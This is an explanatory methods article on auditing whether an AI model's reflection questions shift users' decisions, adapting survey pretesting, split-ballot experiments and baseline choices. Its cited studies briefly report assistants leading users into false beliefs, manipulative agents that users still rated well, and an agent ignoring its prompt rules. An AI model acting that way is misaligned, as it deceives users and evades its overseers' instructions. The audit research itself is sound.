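# Testing whether an AI assistant's reflection questions shift users' conclusions: cognitive interviews, behavior coding and split-ballot experiments

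## What a reflection question is and how surveys test wording

When people bring a decision to an AI assistant, it sometimes replies with a question instead of advice. If someone mentions a plan to move abroad, the assistant might ask, "What would you miss most?" This is a *reflection question*, which an assistant asks to help a user think through their own view or decision. "Which country do you have in mind?" is not a reflection question, because the assistant asks it to collect information it needs before it can offer anything useful.

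The wording of a reflection question can affect the conclusion a user reaches. Survey researchers are familiar with this problem, and have checked questions before using them since about the 1930s, when modern sample surveys began. They call this *pretesting*. An assistant's developer or an outside auditor can use the same methods to test the questions an assistant asks.

Take an invented case. A user is deciding whether to leave a job and asks an assistant to help her think about it. The assistant could ask either of these:

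- Wording A: "What would staying another year cost you?"
- Wording B: "What would leaving now cost you?"

A sensible friend might ask either question, but wording A prompts the user to look for reasons to leave, and wording B for reasons to stay. The auditor wants to know whether that affects the user's *conclusion*, meaning what she believes, prefers or intends to do after the exchange, as she reports it or shows it by a choice. A *shift* is a difference in users' conclusions that the question caused, and its size can only be given relative to a stated comparison. In an invented example, if 50 percent of users who got wording A meant to resign afterwards, and 40 percent of those who got wording B, the shift for A measured against B is 10 points. Measured against users who got no question, A might account for all 10 points or none of them.

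### The forbid/allow experiment

In 1941, Donald Rugg published the classic demonstration that a single word can change survey answers. Half of a national sample, picked at random, heard "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" The other half heard the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". The two versions should have produced the same result, since a government that does not allow a speech forbids it. *Forbid Or Allow?*, Frankovic's article for CBS News, reports that 75 percent of respondents would "not allow" the speeches, but only 54 percent would "forbid" them. Rugg's explanation, quoted in a textbook figure in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties easier to see.

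Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the United States in the 1970s, and Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz tried the two verbs in West Germany in 1982. Both teams found the gap. Martin (2006) notes in *Survey Questionnaire Construction* that the gap lasted more than fifty years, even as support for free speech grew on both versions of the question.

In *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, which covers four experiments with 1,008 German adults, Hippler and Schwarz attributed the gap to indifferent people, who say no both when asked whether to allow the speeches and when asked whether to forbid them. The first "no" counts as opposition to the speeches and the second as tolerance. If everyone in Rugg's surveys answered yes or no, this group would have to be 21 percent of people, because 25 percent would allow the speeches and 54 percent would forbid them.

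Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether "forbid" and "allow" affect respondents while they locate an attitude or only while they fit it to one of the answers offered. *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'* (2006) supports the second explanation, that people with similar attitudes translate them differently into yes or no. The leading hypothesis had been that moderates avoid "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" because both sound extreme. Ten experiments showed that this was only part of the explanation. Answers to "allow" questions also had less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions, so a "no" to an "allow" question could stand for a wider range of views.

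The gap also varies from question to question. In the 1989 General Social Survey, a large American survey, 34 percent would forbid a speech by an admitted communist and almost the same share, 35 percent, would not allow one. In the same survey, 19 percent wanted the law to forbid marriages between blacks and whites, while 32 percent did not want the law to allow them. Holleman's meta-analysis found a large average effect, but Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, stress that the effect varies widely around that average and sometimes reverses. They then ran twelve experiments in which readers rated texts using thirteen pairs of opposites, and only five pairs showed an effect that held up across the studies. For one of the five, personal/impersonal, the average difference was 0.59 points on a scale of roughly seven, with a standard deviation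 between studies of 0.81. The effect of a phrasing on one topic is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another, so an auditor needs to test the particular question.

Rugg's forbid and allow questions asked for the same opinion in different words, so the gap between their answers is a *wording effect*, a difference that phrasing alone produces. In the job example, wordings A and B ask about different things. They are closer to a pair that Pew Research Center's *'Good jobs' vs. 'jobs'* describes, in which 60 percent of Americans thought there were plenty of "jobs" in their area and 48 percent thought there were plenty of "good jobs". People can answer those two questions differently without contradicting themselves, just as a user can correctly say that she would lose a promotion by staying and a pension by leaving. The auditor therefore learns very little from comparing the answers to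 A with the answers to B. The auditor has to compare users' conclusions instead, by asking every user afterwards, in identical words, what they now intend to do.

### Four steps from question to answer

Survey researchers often divide answering a question into four steps: understanding the question, recalling relevant material, forming a judgment from it, and reporting an answer in the form the question calls for. Martin cautions that little research has shown that people go through these steps in order. Even so, the model is a good way to list the points where wording can affect an answer.

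At the first step, wording brings in assumptions. "What would staying another year cost you?" presupposes, as linguists say, that staying has a cost, and a person who answers implicitly accepts this. Martin cites an experiment by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus, who showed people films of accidents and asked some whether they had seen "a broken headlight" and others whether they had seen "the broken headlight". The second group said yes more often, whether or not the film contained one. A designer can remove the presupposition by asking "What, if anything, would staying cost you?" People also look past the literal question to what they think the questioner is after, so a user may take wording A as a hint that the assistant thinks she should go. Ordinary words also vary in meaning from reader to reader more than question writers expect. The survey researcher William Belson found that even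 "children" and "work" mean different things to different respondents, so "cost" surely will too, with some users thinking of money and others of their health.

What people recall depends on the cues they are given. When the US government redesigned its crime victimization survey, researchers compared two sets of reminders, one with more about street crime and the other with more about activities around the home. Both produced the same overall rate of victimization, but respondents given the first set reported more street crimes and many more incidents involving strangers. This is partly because a cue helps people remember what it names but can make related things harder to remember, so a respondent who hears "knife" is less likely to think of "poison". Wording A is also a cue, and it may remind her of the tedious meetings and the missed raise while making it a little harder to think of the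 colleagues she would lose.

People then base their judgment on what comes to mind, though wording also affects whether they count it. Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans about a respected politician before asking them to rate his party. Some respondents had to say which party he had belonged to for over twenty years, and they let their regard for him count toward the party. Others had to say which office he held, "setting him aside from party politics", and they left him out of the rating. Question order also matters. In an American experiment, people were much more willing to let Communist reporters into the United States if they had first answered a question about letting American reporters into a Communist country, apparently because the first answer committed them to even treatment. So an assistant that asks both A and B may not be neutral, because the first question may affect how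 users answer the second.

The last step is reporting an answer, and the options offered limit what people report. Schuman and Presser asked Americans to name the country's most important problem just as a cold spell raised fears of an energy shortage. One respondent in five named food and energy shortages when the question came without a list of answers, but only one person volunteered that answer when the list omitted it. Similarly, if an assistant asks "So, are you leaning toward staying or leaving?", a user who would rather cut her hours may not say so.

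If Holleman's account is right, the forbid/allow gap arises mostly at this fourth step, where the respondent's attitude stays the same and only the yes or no changes. An effect at the second or third step matters more to someone auditing an assistant, since a user who has recalled different things and weighed them differently may reach a different view.

### Three methods for finding faults

For much of the history of surveys, researchers usually pretested a questionnaire by having interviewers try it on a handful of people each and report what had gone wrong. One leading expert thought 12 to 25 interviews were usually enough to reveal the major difficulties, but Presser, Couper and colleagues (2004), in *Methods for Testing and Evaluating Survey Questions*, know of no scientific evidence for this. Such pretests miss many faults because a respondent can misunderstand a question, pick an answer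 and move on without anyone noticing. Researchers have since turned to other methods, of which cognitive interviews, behavior coding and split-ballot experiments suit an assistant's questions.

*Cognitive interviews* are meant to find misunderstandings that people don't voice. The interviewer finds out how a person understood a question and arrived at an answer, either by having the person say their thoughts while answering (a *think-aloud*) or by asking follow-up questions (*verbal probes*). Belson did something similar in London in the mid-1960s. His interviewers conducted 265 interviews, going back to people the day after a survey to ask what they had taken the questions to mean and how they had worked out their answers. His method had little influence on pretesting, possibly because it took so much labor. The idea returned after a conference of cognitive scientists and survey researchers.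 In 1984 Loftus applied to survey questions a think-aloud technique that Herbert Simon and his colleagues had used to study problem solving, and in 1985 the US National Center for Health Statistics set up the first laboratory for testing questionnaires this way. In the job example, a cognitive interview could show that a user heard wording A as advice to resign, but not how many others heard it that way or whether it changed what they decided.

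Charles Cannell and his colleagues at the University of Michigan developed *behavior coding* in the 1960s to check interviewers' work. Coders go through recorded interviews and assign standard codes to what the interviewer and respondent do at each question, such as when the interviewer changes the wording or the respondent asks what it means. A few European researchers started using the codes to judge the questions themselves in the late 1970s, and American pretesters followed about a decade later. The method identifies questions that cause visible trouble, but *Pretesting* (Caspar, Peytcheva and colleagues, 2016) lists as one weakness that it does not show exactly what is wrong with a question that collects many codes. It also misses misreadings that neither party notices, and a leading question that the user answers smoothly is likely to look fine.

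Rugg's study was a *split-ballot experiment*, in which the researcher randomly assigns people to different wordings and compares their answers. Krosnick (2010), in *Experiments for Evaluating Survey Questions*, dates comparisons of this general kind back a hundred years. Random assignment removes systematic differences between the groups, so if the conditions differ only in wording, a gap too large for chance must come from the wording. This is the only one of the three methods that measures how much a wording matters. It doesn't explain the gap, and it measures only net movement. If wording A pushed ten users toward leaving and ten others toward staying, the shifts would cancel out and the experiment would show no effect. Krosnick adds that comparing groups cannot show which individuals would have answered differently.

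### Where a reflection question departs from a survey question

All of this work assumes that a survey question should record a view without changing it. When the wording changes the answers, the researcher treats this as a measurement error and looks for a better wording. An assistant, by contrast, asks a reflection question so that the user will think of something she had not thought of. If she changes her mind as a result, that is not in itself a fault and may mean the question worked.

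The choice between "forbid" and "allow" can also affect how far people change their minds. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments, with 655 participants in total, on genetically modified organisms, euthanasia and barbecuing in public places. In the first, 151 students rated a proposal either to forbid or to allow barbecues in public parks, read arguments on the subject, and rated the proposal again. Those with the "forbid" version moved further from their starting opinion, toward the opposite side, and the other two experiments had the same result. The third experiment points to a reason. People judged the arguments for and against their own side more evenly under "forbid", while under "allow" they favored the ones they already agreed with.

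In this study, changing one verb changed people's conclusions, not only the answers they ticked. The participants read prepared arguments in Polish and no assistant asked them anything, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a chat about a job. The result is hard to call a defect, because people also gave the other side a fairer hearing under the wording that moved them more. A test that scored every shift as bias would have penalized that wording.

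The auditor of an assistant also lacks a check available in some surveys. Survey researchers can compare reported doctor visits with medical records to see which wording produced more accurate answers, but no record shows whether the user in the example should leave her job. If more users plan to resign after wording A than after wording B, the experiment shows that the choice of question mattered, and by how much. It doesn't show whether A talked people into leaving, B talked them into staying, or one of the two helped them see something they had been avoiding. Before seeing the results, the auditor has to decide which of those outcomes would count against a question.

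## Deciding what counts as an unwanted shift

To decide what counts as an unwanted shift, an auditor has to choose what to test, what to compare it with, what to measure afterwards, and which standard to hold the result to. An auditor who makes these choices after seeing the data can usually find one combination under which the assistant passes and another under which it fails.

### A wording, an instruction or a conversation

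One fixed wording is the simplest thing to test. Everyone in a group gets exactly the same question, so the auditor knows which wording produced any shift, but the result applies only to that wording. This suits a developer who wants to build a set question into an app, such as one that appears whenever a user mentions resigning.

In most assistants, the model writes a new reflection question for each user, following an instruction such as "Ask one open question that helps the user weigh the decision." An auditor can test the instruction by randomly assigning users to a model that has it or to one that doesn't. The measured shift is then an average over all the questions the model wrote.

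The model may not do what the instruction asks, though. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, coded all 17,930 turns from a trial in which young adults planned their careers with an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The trial ran twice, with new participants the second time and a new prompt that told the agent to ask "gently challenging follow-up questions". The agent raised a doubt of its own in 1.2 percent of its turns under the new prompt and 1.1 percent under the old one, which never mentioned challenge. Had an auditor used these two prompts to test whether challenging questions change people's plans, neither group would have met much challenge, so a result of "no shift" would not have answered the question. The agent did better with rules that can be checked by counting. For example, it kept 72 percent of its replies to a two-sentence limit. But it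 still asked several questions in 39 percent of its turns under the old prompt, which allowed only one at a time. An auditor who tests an instruction therefore has to record the questions the model asks and report them along with the shift.

A whole conversation is closest to what users get, and some effects arise only there. The career program required participants to make decisions, such as choosing a goal or an obstacle to tackle. When the agent asked for a decision, 15.3 percent of the answers were not decisions, and the agent almost always asked again. Just over half of those exchanges then ended in a commitment, worded more weakly than any other kind. After adjusting for initial doubt, participants who received one standard deviation more requests to decide finished the study with a quarter of a standard deviation more doubt about their plans. Nepal and colleagues do not claim that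 the requests caused the doubt, since the agent asked again when people hesitated, and hesitant people may end up doubtful anyway. A test of a single question would not have included these repeated requests.

The drawback of testing conversations is that they differ in many ways at once. Besides asking questions, the agent praised, summarized and advised, and 45 percent of its requests for a decision came with praise in the same turn. If users end up more inclined to resign, the auditor can't tell which question caused the shift, or whether any question did. But the unit tested has to match the claim, so an auditor who wants to say that an assistant steers people on career decisions has to test conversations, and may then have to test single wordings to find out why.

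### What to compare it with

Wording A was "What would staying another year cost you?" The auditor could compare it with any of these:

- The mirrored wording, which is wording B: "What would leaving now cost you?"
- A balanced wording: "What would you lose by staying another year, and what would you lose by leaving now?"
- A neutral prompt to think: "Take a few minutes to think your decision over."
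- No question, with the user chatting about something unrelated or doing another task.

The auditor can compare the assistant's question with the mirrored wording to find out whether it matters which of the two the assistant asks. Comparing it with the balanced wording measures the effect of mentioning only one side, and comparing it with the neutral prompt measures what the question does beyond giving the user time to think. The auditor needs the group with no question to find out whether asking had any effect at all.

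The estimated effect of a chatbot depends a good deal on the comparison group. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans rate a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, on a seven-point scale. Participants then spent seven minutes talking with a chatbot that asked reflection questions, writing answers to much the same questions on their own, or watching an unrelated video. When they rated the policy again, 30.1 percent of the chatbot group, 23.0 percent of the writing group and 17.4 percent of the video group changed their rating. Because the video had nothing to do with the policy, 17.4 percent is roughly the share of people who will give a different answer when asked twice. Without a comparison group, the full 30.1 percent would have been credited to the chatbot. Its effect was 12.7 percentage points measured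 against the video and 7.1 against the writing.

A neutral prompt to think can itself shift people's positions. The people who wrote alone had to state their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. They ended up with slightly more extreme positions than the people who watched the video, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations that was barely statistically significant.

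An assistant with no assigned opinion is not a safe baseline either. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on views of feminism with 616 people in the UK. Some talked aloud with a version of GPT-4o instructed to maintain that feminism had gone too far, some with a version instructed to maintain that it had not gone far enough, and some with a version given no stance. A control group recorded their own views without AI. Opinions moved toward "not far enough" even among people who talked with the version that had no stance. Using that group as the neutral reference would have understated the influence of the "not far enough" version and overstated the influence of the "too far" version.

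### What to measure

The main outcome is usually a position on a scale. In the job example, every user could answer "How likely are you to leave your job in the next year?" from 0 (certain to stay) to 100 (certain to leave). If users also answer it before the exchange, the auditor can see whose position changed. But giving a rating also prompts users to reflect, and they may stick to a number they have already given. To limit this, Li and colleagues asked only for the stance beforehand, and Frantzi and colleagues hid their one question among two others, on social media and climate change.

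Two users who both answer 70 can differ in how sure they are, so certainty needs its own question. How firmly people talk during the chat is a poor measure of certainty. Participants in the career trial worded their plans more firmly at the end of a session than at the start (4.32 versus 4.11 on a five-point scale), but in the end-of-program survey they reported slightly more doubt than people who had answered nearly the same questions on a form.

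What people do may also differ from what they say they intend. The auditor can't wait to see whether someone resigns, but can offer a smaller step toward leaving, such as opening a page of job listings or booking a free call with a career adviser. It also helps to ask users to list the reasons that mattered to them. If two groups report the same intention but the users who got wording A list only complaints about the job, the question changed what they thought about without changing their intention.

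The auditor can repeat all of these measures some weeks later, when the answers may be different. After the second rating, participants in the policy experiment discussed the policy in groups of three and rated it once more. Between the first and last ratings, the chatbot group moved 0.73 points on average, the writing group 0.76 and the video group 0.79. The chatbot group changed their ratings sooner, but not by more in the end, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbot did not systematically steer people. That is reassuring for users who go on to discuss the matter with others, but the second rating is more relevant to users who act soon after the chat, such as someone who writes a resignation letter the same evening.

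With this many outcomes, some will show a difference by chance. Nepal and colleagues ran 32 tests relating what the agent did over the whole program to how participants ended up, and only the link between doubt and requests for a decision remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. It is safest to name one main outcome in advance and treat the others as supporting evidence.

### Shift, gap and spread

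Let $\bar{Y}_A$ be the average position, from 0 to 100, of users who got wording A, and $\bar{Y}_C$ the average in the comparison group. The average shift is

$$\Delta_A = \bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_C$$

The gap between the two wordings is

$$G = \bar{Y}_A - \bar{Y}_B = \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

The comparison group drops out of the second formula, so the gap is the same whichever baseline the auditor prefers.

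Both of these are differences between averages, in which opposite shifts cancel out. To catch them, the auditor needs the spread of positions in each group, measured by the standard deviation $s$, which is roughly how far a typical user is from the average. The change in spread is

$$S_A = s_A - s_C$$

If users also gave a rating beforehand, the auditor can subtract each group's starting spread first.

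In this invented example, half the users in every group start at 40, leaning toward staying, and half start at 60, leaning toward leaving. The table shows their positions afterwards.

| Group | Users who started at 40 | Users who started at 60 | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 40 | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Wording A | 25 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Wording B | 30 | 70 | 50 | 20 |

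This could easily happen. When wording A asks what staying would cost, a user who already wants to leave can list many costs and becomes more convinced she should go. A user who likes her job can think of very few and concludes that staying must be fine. Wording B works the same way in reverse. The average shift is zero for both wordings, so the gap between them is also zero, yet wording A has raised the spread by 15 points and wording B by 10. Counting choices would not reveal this either, because if everyone above 50 resigns, half of each group resigns.

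The spread can also miss changes. If half the users were at 40 and half at 60, and a question made them swap positions, every user would have changed her mind but the average and the spread would stay the same. Only ratings from the same people before and after can show this. The usual summary is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, and it needs a comparison group because people's ratings fluctuate anyway. In the policy experiment, the average change between the first two ratings was 0.42 points for the chatbot group and 0.24 for those who had watched the video.

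Some formal proposals for limiting AI influence also rely on averages. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, would cap the distance

$$d(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t])$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for a person's preferences at time $t$, $\pi$ for the way the AI system behaves, and $\pi_0$ for a baseline way of behaving. The $\mathbb{E}$ means that the formula compares expected preferences. If an auditor applied it to the groups in the table, with each group's average as the expected value, the distance would be zero and both wordings would pass.

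In real exchanges, people do shift in opposite directions. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) counts cases in which participants hardened against a chatbot's framing. This happened in 32 of 62 exchanges with a chatbot that pushed for an increase, 11 of 46 with one that pushed for a decrease, and none of 68 with a neutral one. In an average, these participants' shifts would offset those of the people the chatbot persuaded.

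### Should mirrored wordings lead to the same conclusions?

The auditor can't tell from these numbers alone whether a shift is unwanted, so she also needs a standard. The easiest one to apply is that a user's conclusion shouldn't depend on which of two mirrored questions the assistant happens to ask. A pair passes if the gap $G$ falls within the *equivalence margin*, the largest shift the auditor has decided in advance to treat as negligible. The auditor can apply this standard without knowing whether the user ought to leave her job, because a decision that depends on an arbitrary choice between two reasonable questions is a problem whichever way the user decides.

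The standard detects only differences between the wordings, so it misses any effect they share. Both wordings in the table would pass, as would two questions that both made users more anxious about the decision or both pressed them to decide before they were ready.

The standard can also fail a question for bringing up something the user had overlooked, which is what reflection questions are meant to do. A gap between A and B may mean only that each question raises considerations the other leaves out. That would be a reason to ask both, or to ask a balanced question, and it would be odd to say that either one had manipulated the user.

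It also isn't always clear what a question's mirror image is. Wording A mentions "another year" and wording B mentions "now", which may make leaving sound more abrupt. The opposite of "What would you miss most?" could be "What would you be glad to get away from?" or "What would you gain?", and the two might well give different gaps.

### Should shifts resemble those from informed discussion?

Another approach is to check whether the assistant changes people's minds in a similar way to a process that most people consider fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organizers survey randomly chosen citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. People who disagree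 about tax policy might still agree that this is a legitimate way to change one's mind about it.

Hewitt and colleagues took 65 policy proposals from four such polls, held in the United States between 2019 and 2023 with 393 to 962 participants each. The proposals covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, voting rules, and how AI chatbots should behave. The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, while the other quarter, the control group, chatted with it about travel. Because half the topics were about chatbots, merely using one might have changed people's views. The control group allowed the researchers to rule that out.

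The models had almost no instructions, because the aim was to test their normal behavior. Participants could open with a ready-made message asking the chatbot to be their discussion partner while they explored their own views. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Everyone rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after.

About 44 percent of those who discussed their topic said the chat had changed their views. The average participant's ratings moved by 0.94 points on the general political proposals and by 1.30 on those about chatbots, though these figures include ordinary variation in people's ratings. In the main test, proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in the chats, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). The travel group showed no such pattern. The association also held within groups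 defined by party and by initial attitude, and the six models shifted people's views in nearly the same way.

In the deliberative polls, participants' ratings moved closer together, with the standard deviation falling by 0.13. After the chats, the ratings spread out, with the standard deviation rising by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. The rise was larger than chance would explain, but the difference from the travel group fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), so it is uncertain how much of the rise came from discussing the topic. Deliberation also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the chats barely changed it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more than political opponents do, but they did not test this.

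A chatbot could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll by quite different means, so the researchers call a match a *prima facie* case for the model and advise developers not to train toward the benchmark. They grant that nobody can choose a poll's briefing materials from a "view from nowhere". The ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and all the data are American. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left out immigration. A chatbot might also do better than a poll, for example by giving someone an important fact that the poll's participants never heard, and then it would be wrong to mark it down for diverging. The researchers recommend looking into large divergences one at a time, and being especially wary of any that would benefit the company that makes the model.

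Deliberative polls are even harder to use as a benchmark for an assistant that helps people with their own lives. The association holds across 65 proposals, so it is weak evidence about any single one, and an auditor with one reflection question has only one data point. There is no deliberative poll on whether the user in the example should leave her job, though an auditor could build something similar by having people with the same dilemma talk with others who had stayed and others who had left. But a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think on reflection, which is a reasonable guide to tax policy. Two people with the same job can have good reasons to make opposite choices, so neither should be expected to match the average shift in such a group.

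### Should users endorse the change afterwards?

That difficulty suggests leaving the judgment to the user. If she looks back and is glad the assistant asked what it did, it is hard for anyone else to call the shift unwanted. Kanwal and Tran give a formal version, which they call reflective endorsement. It requires that

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

where $\tau$ is everything that happened from the start of the interaction to its end, $\theta_T$ is the person's preferences at the end, $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied she is with what happened when she judges it by those preferences, and $\varepsilon$ is the most dissatisfaction the auditor will tolerate.

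The problem is that the conversation helped to form $\theta_T$, the preferences by which she judges it, so a thorough enough manipulation would pass the test. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence that people come to value an option more, and the rejected one less, because they chose it. Some of her endorsement would therefore occur no matter what the assistant had asked.

People who have been misled often give good ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share of thumbs up was above average where the transcript had signs that the assistant had led the user to a false belief. It was well below average where users had acted in ways that weren't true to their values, and those transcripts often contained regret. So the ratings reflected only the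 harms that users had noticed. In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), participants who dealt with manipulative agents came to rate the harmful options higher, but they rated the agents about as well as other participants rated a neutral one. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) found that personalizing AI advice changed people's behavior with no detectable change in how they rated the AI, though those whose advice drew on their personal context reported feeling more influenced. An auditor may therefore learn more by asking users how much a reflection question influenced them than whether they liked it.

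Users' endorsement of their conclusions would mean more if they knew how the question might have influenced them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) collected about 140,000 prompts from 52 people and gave each a report on how often they had asked an AI to settle personal questions for them. Participants had underestimated how often they did this, and many were surprised and dissatisfied and said they meant to do it less. The study concerned habits rather than a particular decision, but an auditor could use a similar procedure. Some weeks later, the auditor could tell each user that other people had got a different question and had leaned further toward staying, then ask whether she still stands by her conclusion. Her answer would be better informed, though it would still depend partly on how the auditor explained this to her.

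### If no question is neutral, what is the baseline?

These tests assume a neutral baseline from which to measure a shift, and one can object that there isn't one. Every question draws attention to something. Even the balanced wording presents staying and leaving as the only options, when the user might prefer to cut her hours. In the policy experiment, a prompt to think made people's views slightly more extreme. Asking nothing leaves her with whatever was on her mind when she opened the app, perhaps an argument with her manager that morning. On this view, calling a question biased only means that the auditor prefers a different one.

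The premise is right, and Kanwal and Tran accept it. In their view, the choice of baseline depends on the setting. Minimal intervention might do in some cases, while a human tutor might be a better comparison for a tutoring system. They also point out that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing path is harmful, as with addiction.

An auditor can report a shift against several stated comparisons at once, so an audit doesn't need a neutral point. Suppose the average position is 58 after wording A, 55 after the balanced wording, 54 after a prompt to think, and 50 both after wording B and with no question. Wording A then has a shift of 8 points against both B and no question, 4 against the prompt to think and 3 against the balanced wording. A reader who thinks an assistant should always mention both sides will look at the 3-point shift, and one who thinks it should have left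 the user alone will look at the 8-point shift against no question. Together, the comparisons also show that the gap between A and B comes from A, since B gave the same average as no question. If A had a large shift against every comparison, the choice of baseline would hardly matter. If the shift changed sign from one comparison to the next, the auditor would have to report that the verdict depends on the baseline.

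The objection does count against any standard that forbids shifts altogether. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for AI systems that can change what people want. Each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. An audit rule that allowed no shift relative to any comparison would fail every assistant that asked questions.

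One good reason to choose a baseline is that people on both sides of an issue consider it fair. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer to a political question as one that both sides approve of equally, and as highly as possible. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 divisive issues. Answers that gave a paragraph to each side won nearly equal approval, with an average difference between the sides of under 5 percent, and lost less than 10 percent of the approval that people gave to an answer arguing only for their own side. An auditor could borrow the method by asking people who lean toward staying in their jobs, and people who lean toward leaving, which wording of the question is fair. A wording that both groups accept is a better main comparison than one the auditor happens to like. But people could approve of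 a wording that still influences them, since users also approved of agents that manipulated them. The auditor has to record the main comparison before the results come in, because anyone with four comparisons to choose from can report only the most flattering.

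## Collecting the assistant's questions and reviewing them against a checklist

Survey researchers start pretesting with a draft questionnaire, but an assistant writes each reflection question during the conversation. A user who mentions leaving her job might get "What would staying another year cost you?" on Monday and "What does a good week at work look like for you?" on Tuesday. The auditor therefore first collects a sample of the assistant's questions to find out what it tends to ask. The sample will contain far more wordings than anyone could practically test on people, so the auditor uses a checklist to pick out the ones most worth testing.

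### Sampling the questions

The auditor first chooses topics on which people ask the assistant for help with decisions, such as jobs, relationships or money, and describes several user situations within each. The users should lean in different directions, since the assistant may ask different questions of someone who wants to leave a job than of someone who wants to stay. Each situation needs a few differently worded opening messages so that the results don't depend on one phrasing. Some reflection questions come up only after several turns, so the auditor can also script the user's later messages.

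The next step is to send each message many times to the version of the assistant that users get. A developer can run the model with the deployed *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Outside auditors usually can't see the system prompt, so they should use the public app, since the model without that prompt may ask different questions. Every run needs a new chat with any memory feature turned off, or earlier runs may influence later ones. In *Generative AI as a Safety Net for Survey Question Refinement*, Metheney and Yehle (2025) had ChatGPT comment on 262 survey questions. They opened a new chat for every prompt and kept the web version's default settings to get the comments an ordinary user would get. The auditor should also record the date and the model version, since a developer can change the model or the system prompt at any time.

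The number of runs depends on how rare a question the auditor wants to catch. If a question appears in a fraction $p$ of replies to a message, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a question at least once, you need 59 runs if it appears in 5 percent of replies and 299 if it appears in 1 percent. The rarer question may still matter if millions of people use the assistant.

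Real transcripts are a useful addition where users have agreed to share them. They contain situations the auditor would not have thought of and, unlike generated replies, show how common each situation is. Users who agree to share may not be typical, though, and the auditor has to remove names, employers and other identifying details before anyone reviews the text.

The collection will contain many repeats, and the auditor should merge them cautiously. "What would you miss most?" and "What would you miss the most?" can count as one wording. Two questions that differ only in a detail the user supplied, such as "your nursing job" and "your teaching job", can also count as one. But "What would staying cost you?" and "What, if anything, would staying cost you?" have to stay separate, because the audit is about such differences in wording. Software that merges sentences of similar meaning would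 probably combine them, so a person should check its work. The auditor counts how often each wording came up, then groups the wordings by what the assistant is asking the user to consider.

Here is an invented sample for the job example, with 100 replies generated for each situation.

| User's situation | Replies with a reflection question | Costs of staying | Costs of leaving | Both options | Something else |
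|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated leaning | 82 | 30 | 14 | 20 | 18 |
| Leans toward leaving | 74 | 41 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Leans toward staying | 78 | 12 | 29 | 17 | 20 |
| Has another offer that expires on Friday | 55 | 24 | 9 | 6 | 16 |

The assistant asked about the costs of staying 41 times when users leaned toward leaving and 12 times when they leaned toward staying, so it tended to ask users for reasons to do what they already wanted to do.

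This affects how the auditor should read a later experiment. In the earlier invented example, wording A moved users 15 points further in the direction they already leaned, and the average shift was zero only because the two groups were the same size. If 41 of every 53 users who get wording A already lean toward leaving, as in this table, the average shift among the people who get it is

$$\frac{41 \times 15 - 12 \times 15}{53} \approx 8$$

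points toward leaving. An experiment that gave wording A to equal numbers of both groups and reported only the average would miss this. The auditor needs the sample to know who gets each question as well as what the questions are.

### The Question Appraisal System

Willis and Lessler's *Question Appraisal System QAS-99* (1999) is one of the most widely used checklists for reviewing draft survey questions. They based it on a version they had developed for a health survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The reviewer takes one question at a time and makes 27 yes/no decisions in eight steps, each about whether the question has a particular fault, such as an undefined technical term. For every "yes", the reviewer notes what is wrong.

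The manual tells reviewers to be strict and to flag a fault when in doubt. It explains that one step may catch a problem another missed, and it puts finding a problem ahead of classifying it correctly. That priority is sensible because reviewers often disagree about the classification. In *Improving the Question Appraisal System (QAS)*, Schaad, Jans and Scott had a junior and a senior researcher review ten questions from a survey on opioids. The two agreed that nine of the questions had some problem, but named a type of problem in common on only five. An auditor can have two people review each question separately and keep every problem either of them flags.

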